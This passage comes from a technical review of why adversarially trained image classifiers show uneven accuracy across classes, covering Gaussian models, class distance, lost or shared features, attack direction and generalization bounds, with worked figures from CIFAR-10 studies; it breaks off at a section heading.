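The rare class needs the larger budget, because training then moves its examples farther towards the common class and pushes the boundary back. With m = 2 and R = 2, a budget of 0.5 for the common class requires 1.07 for the rare one, and both classes then have a clean error of 2.3%. A solution with ε₂ below m exists only if m − ε₁ is greater than √(2 ln R). For R = 10, m − ε₁ would have to exceed 2.15, so no pair of budgets would work for m = 2.

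To apply the idea to many classes, Zhang and colleagues make each class's extra budget proportional to the square root of the logarithm of its imbalance ratio. That expression is only an upper bound on the difference their theorem requires. With ε₁ fixed at 0.5 in the same example, the necessary extra budget rises from 0.30 at R = 1.5 to 0.57 at R = 2 and 1.27 at R = 3, much faster than it would under the square-root rule.

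On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with a 10-to-1 imbalance, their method raised robust accuracy on the rarest 80% of classes from 13.3% to 16.3%. The method also increases the budgets gradually at the start of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unequal budgets. In their separate tests, making the budgets more unequal improved robust accuracy up to a point and then reduced it.

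The result doesn't clearly confirm the moving-boundary theory, because the method of Wei and colleagues, which gives smaller budgets to classes with low robust accuracy, raised the same figure to 15.4%. The two methods set budgets by nearly opposite rules and both helped, so at least part of the improvement probably has another cause.

### No gap at equal frequencies

When the classes have the same covariance and frequency, the model predicts no gap in clean or robust accuracy, so it can't explain the gap on balanced CIFAR-10. Treating the task as one class against the other nine doesn't explain it either, because the ratio is 1 to 9 for every class.

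Hu and colleagues' experiments with balanced classes show the same limitation. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. Under one of their strongest attack settings, adversarial training gave a clean accuracy of 19% on one class and 85% on the other, compared with 71% and 74% for standard training. They attribute such differences to one class being harder to learn than the other, and a model with identical covariances leaves out this difference in difficulty.

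The model also has only two classes. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* shows that with three Gaussian classes in a row, the best robust classifier sometimes never predicts the middle class, even when that class is nearly as common as the other two.

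## Classes that lie close together

Robust CIFAR-10 classifiers confuse cats with dogs far more often than with trucks. In *DAFA*, Lee and colleagues argue that a class loses accuracy under attack mainly because it lies close to other classes, and less because of its own spread. But their two-class theorem depends on the classes having unequal spread. With three or more classes, distance alone can widen the gap in robust accuracy, but the clean errors stay the same unless the perturbation budget is very large.

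### Two classes at different distances

Lee and colleagues use the Gaussian model of Xu and colleagues but let one class move. The hard class has a standard deviation of k, and its centre is at η in every input. The other class has a standard deviation of 1 and its centre at −αη, so raising α moves it away and increases the half-separation m. (The paper writes σ for the ratio called k here.)

Theorem 1 states that the hard class's clean error after standard training and its robust error after adversarial training both fall as α rises. One calculation covers both, because the robust error at half-separation m equals the clean error that standard training would give at m − ε. At the best boundary, the hard class's margin in its own standard deviations is

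v = [2km − √(4m² + 2(k² − 1) ln k)] / (k² − 1)

Each extra unit of m adds more than 2/(k + 1) to this margin, so the error falls.

By Theorem 2, the gap between the two classes also falls. If u is the other class's margin, the gap is the area under the standard bell curve between v and u. This interval has width 2 ln k/(u + v), so as the margins grow it narrows and moves outwards, where the curve is lower. This argument requires v to be positive, but the paper's proof also covers negative values.

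A corollary compares the clean gap after standard training with the robust gap after adversarial training. If the centres are far enough apart relative to the spread, the robust gap exceeds the clean gap by more when the classes are closer together. The next table illustrates all three results with figures calculated from the formulas for k = 2 and a budget of 1.

| Half-separation | Hard class's clean error, standard training (%) | Clean gap, standard training (points) | Hard class's robust error, adversarial training (%) | Robust gap, adversarial training (points) |
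|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 35.2 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The increase is 17.1 points at a half-separation of 2 but only 1.4 points at 4.

In this model, however, unequal spread creates the gap, and closeness only magnifies it. Two equally frequent classes with the same spread have equal errors at every distance.

### A near neighbour and a far one

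With three classes, one can have closer neighbours than another. Suppose classes C, A and B are equally frequent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and are centred at −6, 0 and 3. The best boundaries for clean accuracy are the midpoints, −3 and 1.5. A budget of 0.5 is a third of the distance from A's centre to its boundary with B, but a sixth of the distance to its boundary with C.

A's clean error is the share of its cloud beyond either boundary, Φ(−3) + Φ(−1.5), or 6.8%. Its robust error is Φ(−2.5) + Φ(−1), or 16.5%. C has a single, distant boundary, so its error rises only from 0.1% to 0.6%. The next table shows the errors when the training and test budgets are equal. These figures are calculated directly, not taken from published results.

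| Budget | Robust error, C (%) | Robust error, A (%) | Robust error, B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean error) | 0.1 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 16.5 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 33.1 | 30.9 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |

For the first three rows, adversarial training leaves both boundaries at the midpoints. This follows from a theorem in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* on classifiers that divide the line into three intervals. If the middle class is at zero and a neighbour is at a distance λ, the best robust boundary between them is at a distance from zero of

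λ/2 + ln(p/p′)/(λ − 2ε)

where p is the frequency of the middle class and p′ that of the neighbour. With equal frequencies the logarithm is zero, so the budget has no effect on the boundary. Between A and C, the gap is 6.7 points on clean inputs and 15.9 points at a budget of 0.5, although no boundary has moved.

The formula applies only while the best robust classifier still predicts the middle class, A. An attacker with a budget of ε can push every example out of a region narrower than 2ε, so the best robust classifier either widens such a region or removes it. In this example, it removes A's region once the budget reaches about 1.37. Just below that budget, A's robust error is about 50% and B's is about 45%. Removing A's region does not raise the average robust error, because B and C are so far apart that their errors then fall almost to zero. However, A's clean error jumps from 6.8% to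 100%.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* describes this jump as new to problems with three classes, because with two classes the best boundary moves smoothly as the budget or the class frequencies change. In the paper's example, the middle class makes up 30% of the data and the outer classes 35% each. The best standard classifier predicts the middle class for some inputs, but a robust one never does. The calculation above shows that this can happen even when all three classes are equally common.

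Adversarial training also increases the effect of unequal frequency more when classes are close together. The term λ − 2ε is smaller for a near neighbour, and the budget reduces it by a larger fraction. If A were half as common as B and C, adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 would move A's boundary with B 0.12 units towards A, and its boundary with C 0.02 units. A's clean error would rise from 10.4% to 12.6%.

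### What distance alone can explain

The three-class model explains why similar classes have higher robust error than an isolated one, but not why one of two similar classes does worse than the other. B's errors are almost as high as A's, since each is the other's nearest neighbour and C adds little. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 figures, "cat" had a much higher robust error than "dog", which their closeness to each other can't fully explain. In the model, however, a class with more close neighbours would do worse. If C were at −3 instead of −6, A would have a robust error of 31.7% at a budget of 0.5, against 15.9% for B and C.

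A more serious limitation is that standard and adversarial training produce the same classifier when the classes are equally frequent and the attack budget is below 1.37. The attack alone widens the robust gap, and the clean gap does not change. Fixed distances and equal spreads therefore cannot explain why adversarial training tripled the clean gap between "cat" and "car" on CIFAR-10.

Lee and colleagues use a similar model of three Gaussians to argue that the most efficient way to help a weak class is to move its boundary with its nearest neighbour. In the example above, moving the boundary between A and B by 0.08 units lowers A's clean error by one point and raises B's by 1.1 points. Moving the boundary with C could lower A's error by at most 0.13 points, because so few of A's examples fall on the wrong side of it. The training method *DAFA* applies this idea by shifting weight and budget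 to a weak class, mainly from its neighbours. It raised worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.3% to 30.5%.

Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on only "bird" and "cat" with unequal training budgets to test the Gaussian model's prediction that the boundary between neighbouring classes moves away from the class with the larger budget. As predicted, whichever class had the larger budget had the higher clean and robust accuracy. With all ten classes, unequal budgets helped the worst class under TRADES but harmed it under PGD training. Lee and colleagues suggest that PGD training, which uses only perturbed images, lets the classifier assign the area around a class's clean examples to a third class. The Gaussian model can't represent this because it has only two classes.

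### Changing a class's neighbours

The most direct evidence for the distance account comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues kept the "cat" images the same and changed the other classes. They used TRADES to train one five-class model on "cat", "horse", "deer", "dog" and "bird", and another on "cat", "plane", "ship", "truck" and "car". "Cat" had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first model and the highest in the second.

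The three-class model explains this reversal, because "cat" is one of several similar classes in the first task and the isolated class in the second. A theory in which each class has a fixed difficulty can't explain it. A theory based only on the spread of the "cat" images in pixel space can't either, because that spread was the same in both tasks.

A network that only has to separate cats from vehicles may learn different features, in which cats could be more tightly clustered as well as farther from the other classes. Both models in the experiment were robust, so the comparison shows that neighbouring classes affect robust accuracy, but not how much adversarial training adds to that effect.

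In a second experiment, which does include standard training, Lee and colleagues paired "bird" with "deer", "horse" and "truck", from the nearest class to the farthest, in three two-class tasks. They measured clean accuracy after standard training and robust accuracy after TRADES. As the distance grew, both accuracies rose for "bird" and the gap between "bird" and the other class shrank. The difference between the standard and robust gaps also shrank, as the corollary predicts.

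Distance can't explain why "bird" was the weaker class in these pairings, because the distance between two classes is the same in both directions. When Lee and colleagues paired "deer", "horse" and "truck" with one another, the accuracies were nearly identical, so they infer that these three classes have similar spreads. The results therefore fit the account in Theorem 2, that "bird" is harder for some other reason and closeness makes the difference larger. But three pairs is a small sample, and changing the class paired with "bird" changes more than the distance.

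Under attack, models also confuse similar classes more often than dissimilar ones. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) grouped the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles and found that robust models made most of their errors within a group. With PGD training, robust accuracy ranged from 25.3% to 59.5% on the six animals and from 63.1% to 71.6% on the four vehicles. On SVHN, robust models often confused the digits 6 and 8, which have similar shapes. On STL-10, another set of animal and vehicle photographs, a robust model almost never mistook a dog for a truck.

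Tian and colleagues also found that the confusions were roughly symmetrical, so if a model often labelled one class as another, it often made the opposite mistake too. Boundaries midway between the classes would have this effect. If a boundary had moved a long way towards one class, the errors would be uneven, as in the earlier two-class example with unequal spread, where the adversarially trained classifier's robust error was more than three times as high on the spread class as on the compact class. The symmetry is only approximate, so the boundary may still have moved somewhat.

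Two classes may lie close together for a classifier partly because their images have similar backgrounds, as when people photograph two kinds of animal in similar places. Tian and colleagues improved the robustness of the weakest class just by changing the backgrounds of its test images.

### The distance between classes in pixels

If the classes overlapped at the usual budget, an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into one that could equally be of a dog, and some robust error would be unavoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested for this overlap by finding the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The SVHN value excludes three duplicate or very noisy images.

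| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Attacks on two images can make them identical only if the images are no further apart than twice the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 that limit is about 0.06, and the closest two training images from different classes are more than three times that far apart. Every test image is at least 0.220 from every training image of another class.

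Yang and colleagues then prove that, if all examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has no clean or robust error at a budget of r. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class, measuring the distance to each class from its closest possible example. An unperturbed example is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving it by up to r leaves it at most r from its own class and at least r from every other, so its own class is still at least as close as any other.

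One objection to the distance account, and to Gaussian models in general, is that photographs of different classes may not overlap the way Gaussian classes do. Gaussian distributions extend forever, so Gaussian classes always overlap and some error is inevitable. But if photographs of different classes are always more than twice the perturbation budget apart, no class has to have any robust error, and the closeness of classes in pixels does not make an accuracy gap between them inevitable.

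But the proof requires knowing every possible image of each class, and a real classifier has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee separation for the whole distribution. Their PGD-trained network reached a robust accuracy of about 93% on CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% on test images, so what it learned from the sample did not carry over well to new images.

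Separation in the ℓ∞ norm is also a weak condition. A distance of 0.212 requires only that at least one of the 3,072 colour values differ by 54 or more on a scale from 0 to 255. Two photographs of the same cat in different positions would easily differ by that much. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an image can be closer to an image of another class than to one of its own, even when the distance between classes exceeds the budget. Pixel distance therefore shows whether an attacker could make two known images identical, but it is a poor guide to which class a new image belongs to.

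The distance between classes does not reliably predict robustness. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that datasets with larger distances between classes tended to allow higher robust accuracy. However, three variants of MNIST with the same inter-class distance in input space had robust accuracies ranging from 91.3% to 98.6%. Smoothing the digits made them harder to protect.

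The objection also assumes that a perturbed image still shows its original class. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people often misclassify CIFAR-10 images perturbed by common attacks, although an earlier study found that people given enough time were mostly unaffected. Some attacks may therefore make an image look like another class to people as well as to networks. Such an image would lie close to the other class in appearance, even if its pixel values were far from those of the class's known examples.

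### Measuring distance inside the network

Lee and colleagues measure the distance between classes in a learned representation. They take the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, which describe each image as a list of features, and calculate a central feature vector for each class. The inter-class distance is the straight-line distance between two of these centres. It can be small for cats and dogs even when every cat picture differs from every dog picture in many pixels.

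This makes part of the argument circular. The features come from the same kind of robust model whose errors the distance is supposed to explain, and the last layer chooses a label from those features. If the network confuses cats with dogs, their features will overlap, whatever the cause. Lee and colleagues also report that a class's average distance from the others correlates with its accuracy, but the distance could just be another measure of the errors, not an explanation for them.

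Adversarial training also changes the distances between classes. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, compared the distances between class centres in standard and robust networks, dividing each distance by the distance from the same class to its farthest neighbour. Classes from the same broad group (animals or vehicles) were closer together in the robust networks. They found the same grouping when they removed the non-linear parts of each network and compared the weights linking the pixels to each class. In the robust version, these weights were strongly positively correlated within each group and strongly negatively correlated between the two groups. The pattern appeared even in a purely linear classifier, so it doesn't depend on a deep network.

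Some evidence that these classes lie close together comes from a network that never trained on attacks. Zhi and colleagues plotted the features of a network with standard training and found "cat" closer to "dog", "bird" and "deer" than to "automobile" and "truck". A separate, adversarially trained network often confused "cat", "dog", "bird", "deer" and "frog" with one another under attack. The plot reduces hundreds of features to two dimensions and can distort long distances, as Zhi and colleagues note, and the two networks are not fully independent because they learned from the same images.

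Using a robust model's features to measure similarity is circular, but the claim that similar neighbours make a class less robust doesn't depend on that measurement. Tian and colleagues group classes into animals and vehicles by the meaning of their labels, which requires no network. The "cat" experiment is stronger evidence because it deliberately changes the neighbours and doesn't rely on a measured distance.

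Distances between class centres in a network's feature space aren't yet enough to apply the Gaussian formulas. The formulas also require the distance an attack moves an example in that space, but a budget of 8/255 only limits the change in pixel values. The same budget moves examples by different amounts in feature space depending on the image and the network, so the distance between the "cat" and "dog" centres alone doesn't determine what fraction of the margin between them an attack covers.

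Adversarial training could also raise the clean error of similar classes if it brings them closer together in the representation. If the distances stayed fixed, their clean error would not rise. Suppose that in the three-class example training reduced the distance between A and B from 3 to 2 and left A's distance from C unchanged. A's clean error would rise from 6.8% to 16.0%, while C's would stay at 0.1%. The increase would then be caused by the loss of whatever features had separated A from B.

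## Lost features, attack direction and limited data

Adversarial training can raise the clean error of similar classes by discarding the features that distinguish them. The simplest Gaussian models don't capture this effect because every input has the same class signal, so the robust classifier uses the same inputs as the standard one. These models also leave out the wrong labels that attacks push training examples towards, and they assume that training uses the whole data distribution instead of a finite sample. Researchers have used each of these omitted factors to explain the class gap, but they have proved less about these explanations than about the one based on the moving boundary.

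### Features that a small perturbation can reverse

As in the earlier example with 52 features, a robust linear classifier gives no weight to a feature whose class signal the attacker can cancel. The loss of accuracy depends on what else separates the two classes.

Two invented two-class tasks, one with similar classes and one with dissimilar classes, illustrate the difference. Both have equally frequent classes, independent noise with variance 1, and 48 weak features with class means of −0.5 and +0.5. The similar classes also differ in one strong feature, with means of −1 and +1, and the dissimilar classes differ in nine such features. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.5 in training and testing. The figures are calculated directly.

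| Task | Clean error, standard training (%) | Clean error, adversarial training (%) | Robust error, standard training (%) | Robust error, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | 0.02 | 15.9 | 44.5 | 30.9 |
| Dissimilar classes | under 0.001 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 6.7 |

After standard training, both tasks have almost no clean error. Dropping the weak features leaves the similar classes with a single useful feature and a clean error of 15.9%, while clean error barely rises for the dissimilar classes. Adversarial training raises clean error and lowers robust error in both tasks. The same happened for every CIFAR-10 class in the 2021 measurements, but not in the model with unequal spread.

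The two classes within each task have equal errors, so lost features could explain why cats and dogs do worse than trucks but not why cats do worse than dogs. The calculation is also exact only for linear classifiers and Gaussian data. Applying it to photographs requires the plausible but unproven assumption that similar animals differ mainly in fragile details such as fur texture, while animals and vehicles also differ in overall shape.

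### Features that several classes share

A robust network can also stop using features that the attacker cannot reverse. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, distinguish class-specific features, which belong to one class, from cross-class features, which several classes share. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, which help a classifier tell either vehicle from a frog but also raise the "truck" score on a picture of a car.

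The synthetic model has three classes and six features. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes that have it, and is zero in the others. The classifier gives every class-specific feature the weight w₁ and every shared feature the weight w₂. Training minimizes the highest incorrect-class score minus the correct-class score under an ℓ∞ attack, plus a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

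For an example of class 1, let a be the value of its own feature, b the value of the feature it shares with class 3, and c the value of the one it shares with class 2. Its score exceeds that of class 2 by w₁a + w₂b and that of class 3 by w₁a + w₂c. An attack with budget ε can reduce either lead by 2ε(w₁ + w₂). The loss depends on the smaller lead, and so on the smaller of b and c, which averages μ − σ/√π. The best weights are therefore

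w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ

w₂ = (μ − 2ε − σ/√π)/λ, or zero if this is negative

By Theorem 1, the shared features lose all their weight once the budget reaches (μ − σ/√π)/2, while the class-specific features keep some until it reaches μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, these limits are 0.36 and 0.5.

Theorem 2 states that increasing w₂, the weight on the shared features, from zero to w₁ makes the correct class more likely to score higher than another class under attack. This holds for one other class at a time, but robust accuracy requires the correct class to score higher than both. With the same μ and σ and an attack budget of 0.4, training sets w₂ to zero. Raising w₂ to w₁ would increase the chance of scoring higher than one particular class from 65.5% to 71.4% but reduce the chance of scoring higher than both from 65.5% to 57.4%, so dropping the shared features improves robust accuracy in this example.

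To measure shared features in real networks, Wei, Guo and Wang multiplied each output of the second-to-last layer by its weight in a class's score. They averaged these products over attacked test images of the class and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of classes. Their index is the sum of the positive similarities, with each pair counted twice, so it can't exceed 90 for ten classes. The table gives the index for a network trained on CIFAR-10 with three budgets. The best epoch is the one with the highest robust accuracy on test images.

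| Training budget | Index at epoch 10 | Index at best epoch | Index at last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 36.9% at epoch 10 to 47.8% at the best epoch, then fell to 42.5%. Wei, Guo and Wang infer that the network first learns shared features and later drops them because this further reduces its training loss, and that dropping them causes robust overfitting. The index and robust accuracy decline together, but the measurements don't establish which causes the other. Both fell less when the training labels came partly from another network's graded predictions.

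These results are only indirect evidence about class gaps. The synthetic classes are interchangeable, so they have equal errors at every budget, and the study compares average accuracies, not those of individual classes. A class that depended heavily on shared features might lose more accuracy when a network stopped using them. But a network that stopped using wheels, which vehicles share, should mainly confuse vehicles with animals more often. Tian and colleagues found that robust networks make most of their errors within those two groups. Large class gaps also exist at the best epoch, when the index is highest.

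The index was much lower after standard training than at the best epoch of adversarial training. This suggests that robust networks rely more on features shared by several classes, which would make similar classes less distinct. The comparison is imperfect because Wei, Guo and Wang used clean images for the standard network and attacked images for the robust ones.

### Where attacks push the training examples

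Most adversarial training uses untargeted attacks, which change an example to raise the loss, whatever wrong label results. These attacks tend to push an example across the nearest decision boundary, so the model is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a truck. A targeted attack pushes the example toward one chosen wrong label.

Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *FAIR-TAT*, argue that this preference for near neighbours causes part of the class gap. They illustrate this with two classes that lie close together and a third far from both. Untargeted attacks push examples of each close class towards the other, never towards the third. In this illustration, training then moves the boundary away from the third class, which makes that class more robust but harms the other two.

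The sketch is an unproven hypothesis, and the three-class Gaussian model in the previous section doesn't behave this way. In that model, attacks push most of class A's vulnerable examples towards its near neighbour B, but the best robust boundaries stay at the midpoints until the budget is large enough to eliminate A's region. A network might still behave as the sketch suggests, because it is trained to minimize a smooth loss rather than the error rate, so even correctly classified examples affect its training.

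In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) distinguish source-class unfairness, where some classes are easier to attack than others, from target-class unfairness, where attacked examples end up with some wrong labels more often than others. They measured both in a ResNet-18 after PGD training on CIFAR-10.

To study source-class unfairness, Sun and colleagues counted the small attack steps needed to change the predicted label of an image from each class. Classes that took more steps had higher robust accuracy. This nearly restates the class gap, because the number of steps reflects an example's margin, and robust accuracy is the share of examples with a margin larger than the attack budget. Their other measure, the number of examples in each class that survive a fixed attack, is the class gap itself, as they note.

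For target-class unfairness, Sun and colleagues compared the distribution of labels after the attack with a uniform one. Classes that more examples moved into after the attack tended to have lower robust accuracy. They call the link between target-class unfairness and the accuracy gap between classes a conjecture.

### Classes that attract errors

To measure how strongly a class attracts errors, Medi and colleagues use a false positive score, the share of all misclassified examples that receive that class's label. If errors were spread evenly over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each would score 10%. Across several adversarially trained models from RobustBench, "cat" was among the most common wrong labels. "Airplane" also attracted many errors, even though robust accuracy on airplane images is relatively high.

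The score helps to distinguish the earlier theories. When a boundary moves towards a weak class, the model assigns fewer inputs to that class, and few examples from other classes are mislabelled as belonging to it. In the worked example with unequal spread, more than three-quarters of the examples misclassified under attack after adversarial training receive the label of the compact class, which is the stronger one. "Airplane" fits this pattern, but "cat" does not, because the model mislabels many cats and also labels many examples from other classes as "cat". Overlap with close neighbours would produce both kinds of error.

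Medi and colleagues tested whether attack direction matters by replacing the untargeted attacks in training with targeted ones, choosing each target class with a probability proportional to its false positive score. Because their method also gives each class its own training budget, as the *CFA* method described earlier does, the fairest test of direction is the comparison in which both versions used *CFA*. In that comparison, targeted attacks raised worst-class clean accuracy from 68.1% to 72.0% and worst-class accuracy under PGD from 22.8% to 24.6%. Average clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.8%, but average robust accuracy fell from 50.1% to 48.8%.

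The worst class gained more than the average, as the hypothesis predicts. But targeted attacks are also weaker than untargeted ones, because an untargeted attacker may choose any wrong label and so can reach a loss at least as high as under any single target. Training on weaker attacks would by itself tend to raise clean accuracy and lower average robust accuracy, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of direction.

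BAT, a method from Sun and colleagues, stops each attack when the model's predicted label changes. It trains on the last correctly classified version of the image and the first misclassified one, and encourages the model to spread its predictions for both evenly over the classes. In Sun and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, BAT reduced worst-class robust error by about 10 points compared with PGD training. Medi and colleagues compared BAT with TRADES, the method it builds on. Under AutoAttack, both had a worst-class accuracy of 18.7%, and BAT had a lower average accuracy (44.1% versus 49.8%). BAT did raise worst-class clean accuracy, from 62.9% to 73.4%. It helped the weak classes on clean images in both studies, but the evidence that it makes them more robust is inconsistent.

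### Why a varied class is harder to learn

The same number of training examples can cover one class well and another poorly. If pictures of cats vary more in pose, colour and background than pictures of cars, a new cat picture will on average be less like its closest match in the training set than a new car picture will. The network may fit the training images of both classes perfectly and still make more mistakes on new cats than on new cars.

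Sampling error is larger for more varied classes. If the centre of a Gaussian class is estimated by averaging 5,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, the estimate lies about 0.8 units from the true centre when the standard deviation in each dimension is 1, and about 1.6 units away when it is 2. The more varied class would need four times as many examples for the same precision.

Adversarial training makes limited data a more serious problem because it leaves a much larger difference between training and test accuracy than standard training does, as in the PGD-trained network of Yang and colleagues. If that difference is larger for classes with more varied examples, test accuracy could differ between classes even when training accuracy does not.

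Jin and colleagues found a sign of this in an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10. The class with the lowest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images was not the class with the lowest accuracy on test images. With methods that gave more weight to classes with low training accuracy, the class rankings on training and test images agreed even less. At least part of the class gap therefore comes from how well the network generalizes to new images of each class, although the comparison doesn't show that variety within the classes causes it.

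### A bound for standard training

Learning theory describes this problem with generalization bounds, which give an upper limit on the error on new data using quantities measured on the training set. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that depends on the features of each class. This bound applies to clean error after standard training, so using it to explain adversarial training is an extrapolation.

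The bound covers N training images divided equally among C classes. A network turns each image into a list of features, and the final layer gives every class a score by multiplying the features by that class's weights. For class c, let a be the length of the average feature vector and s the feature spread, which is the root-mean-square distance of the class's feature vectors from that average. The score margin γ, also set separately for each class, is the lead over the strongest wrong class that training demands. It is measured in scores, not as a distance to the boundary. With high probability,

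average clean error ≤ L/ln 2 + (4√2·ΛC/√N) · √(sum over classes of (a² + s²)/γ²) + smaller terms

Here L is the average training loss computed with score differences divided by γ, and Λ is the maximum length allowed for any class's weights. A similar bound for a single class contains a term proportional to √(a² + s²)/γ. A class with more varied features therefore has a looser bound on its error, unless training gives it a larger score margin.

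However, the bound changes only slightly with the variety of a class's features. The sum a² + s² is the mean squared length of the feature vectors, and most of it usually comes from a. On ImageNet, s averages about a third of a. For a class with that ratio, doubling the feature spread would raise √(a² + s²) by only about 14%, whereas a ResNet-50's clean error ranges from 0% to 84% across ImageNet classes. Some models, such as CLIP, scale every feature vector to length 1. This makes the sum 1 for every class, so Zhu and colleagues use a different norm for those models.

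The bound is also far too loose to predict an error rate. If all classes have the same score margin and the same typical feature length r, which is √(a² + s²), the second term becomes

4√2 · C^(3/2)/√N · Λr/γ

For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and 50,000 training images, this term is about 25Λr/γ. Two scores can differ by at most 2Λr for a feature vector of length r, so the term is at least 12.6 for any score margin γ the network can reach, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Setting γ above that range doesn't help, because the training-loss term alone then exceeds 1.

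The measurements and experiments are more informative than the size of the bound. Zhu and colleagues confirmed on ImageNet that classes with low accuracy have more spread-out features, and found that this difference grew during standard training. They then gave each class a score margin proportional to the cube root of a² + s², which minimizes the bound's second term for a fixed average margin. On CIFAR-100, this raised clean accuracy from 56.7% to 60.4% on the hardest third of classes and from 84.5% to 85.1% on the easiest third. Giving every class the same adjusted margin left the hardest third at 56.5%. Adding a penalty on feature spread raised accuracy on the hardest third to 61.9%.

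The experiment shows that margins adapted to the features help the hard classes, as the bound suggests, but not that variety made those classes hard. As with inter-class distance, the argument is partly circular, because confusion about a class could itself scatter that class's features.

### A bound on worst-class robust error

Jin and colleagues' bound applies to robust error. It starts from a confusion matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the share of attacked examples of class j that the model labels i. The diagonal, which holds the correct answers, is set to zero, so each column adds up to the robust error of one class. The largest column total is the worst-class robust error.

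The matrix for all possible data is unknown, so the bound uses the matrix T for the training set. In T, an example counts as an error unless the correct score leads by more than a score margin γ. The spectral norm ‖T‖₂ is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a plain network with D layers of h units and an ℓ2 budget of ε, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − p:

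worst-class robust error ≤ ν‖T‖₂ + O(√(ν²C[Q + ln(Dn/p)] / ((n − 8C)γ²)))

Here C is again the number of classes, n is the number of training examples in the smallest class, and O(·) hides a constant factor. The number ν converts the spectral norm into a limit on the largest column total. Q measures the complexity of the network:

Q = (B + ε)² · D² · h · ln(Dh) · P · S

B is the maximum length of an input vector. P is the product of the squared spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, so it limits how much the network can amplify its input. S is the total, over all layers, of the sum of a layer's squared weights divided by that layer's squared spectral norm.

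The first term describes the errors the network already makes on attacked training images, and the second allows for additional errors on new ones. The second term depends on the network as a whole and on the smallest class. On balanced data it is the same for every class, so the bound can't be used to identify the weak class or explain why its test error rises more than another's.

Jin and colleagues argue that the conversion factor ν is small in practice. In theory, it can be as large as √C, or about 3.2 for ten classes, but in a million randomly generated confusion matrices it never exceeded 1.16. However, random matrices have fairly even errors. If one class made all the errors and they fell equally on the nine other labels, ν would be 3, so the conversion can be loosest when the class gap is largest.

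The allowance for new data is a much bigger problem. In a plain network with 18 layers of 512 units, no score margin can exceed √2 · (B + ε) · √P. With the margin at this maximum and S at its minimum, the second term is about 170 for CIFAR-10, ignoring the hidden constant. Reducing it to 1 would take well over 100 million training images per class. The bound therefore can't predict the worst-class error of such a network, let alone the gap between classes.

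Jin and colleagues added a penalty to TRADES that reduces the spectral norm of the training confusion matrix. For a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 20.7% to 33.8%, and average accuracy from 49.1% to 49.9%. The penalty discourages errors from concentrating in a few classes or pairs of classes. This could help whether those errors came from scarce data, close neighbours or a shifted decision boundary, so the penalty's success is weak evidence for any one of these causes.

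### Training with more images

If limited data caused most of the class gap, training on many more images should shrink it. Jin and colleagues report results for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and for a smaller PreAct-ResNet18 trained without them, both at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255.

| Network | Clean error, average (%) | Clean error, worst class (%) | Robust error, average (%) | Robust error, worst class (%) |
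|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, no synthetic images | 11.2 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 57.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 50 million synthetic images | 4.8 | 11.1 | 16.4 | 35.5 |

The worst class's clean error is 13.9 points above the average in the first network and 6.3 points above it in the second, but it is between 2.2 and 2.3 times the average in both. For robust error, this ratio rises from 1.8 in the first network to 2.2 in the second.

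The larger network may account for some of the improvement. Synthetic images are also an imperfect substitute for new photographs, because a generator may fail to reproduce the unusual examples that matter most for a varied class. Even so, a thousandfold increase in training images roughly halved the average errors without making the worst class any less of an outlier.

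## How well the models predict measured gaps

Corollary 1 of Xu and colleagues implies that adversarial training lowers the easier class's clean error, but in their CIFAR-10 experiments clean error rose for every class, even "car" and "ship", the two easiest. The theories match experiments better in predicting which classes do worst and what happens when training favours one class over its neighbour.

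### Why the easy classes got worse

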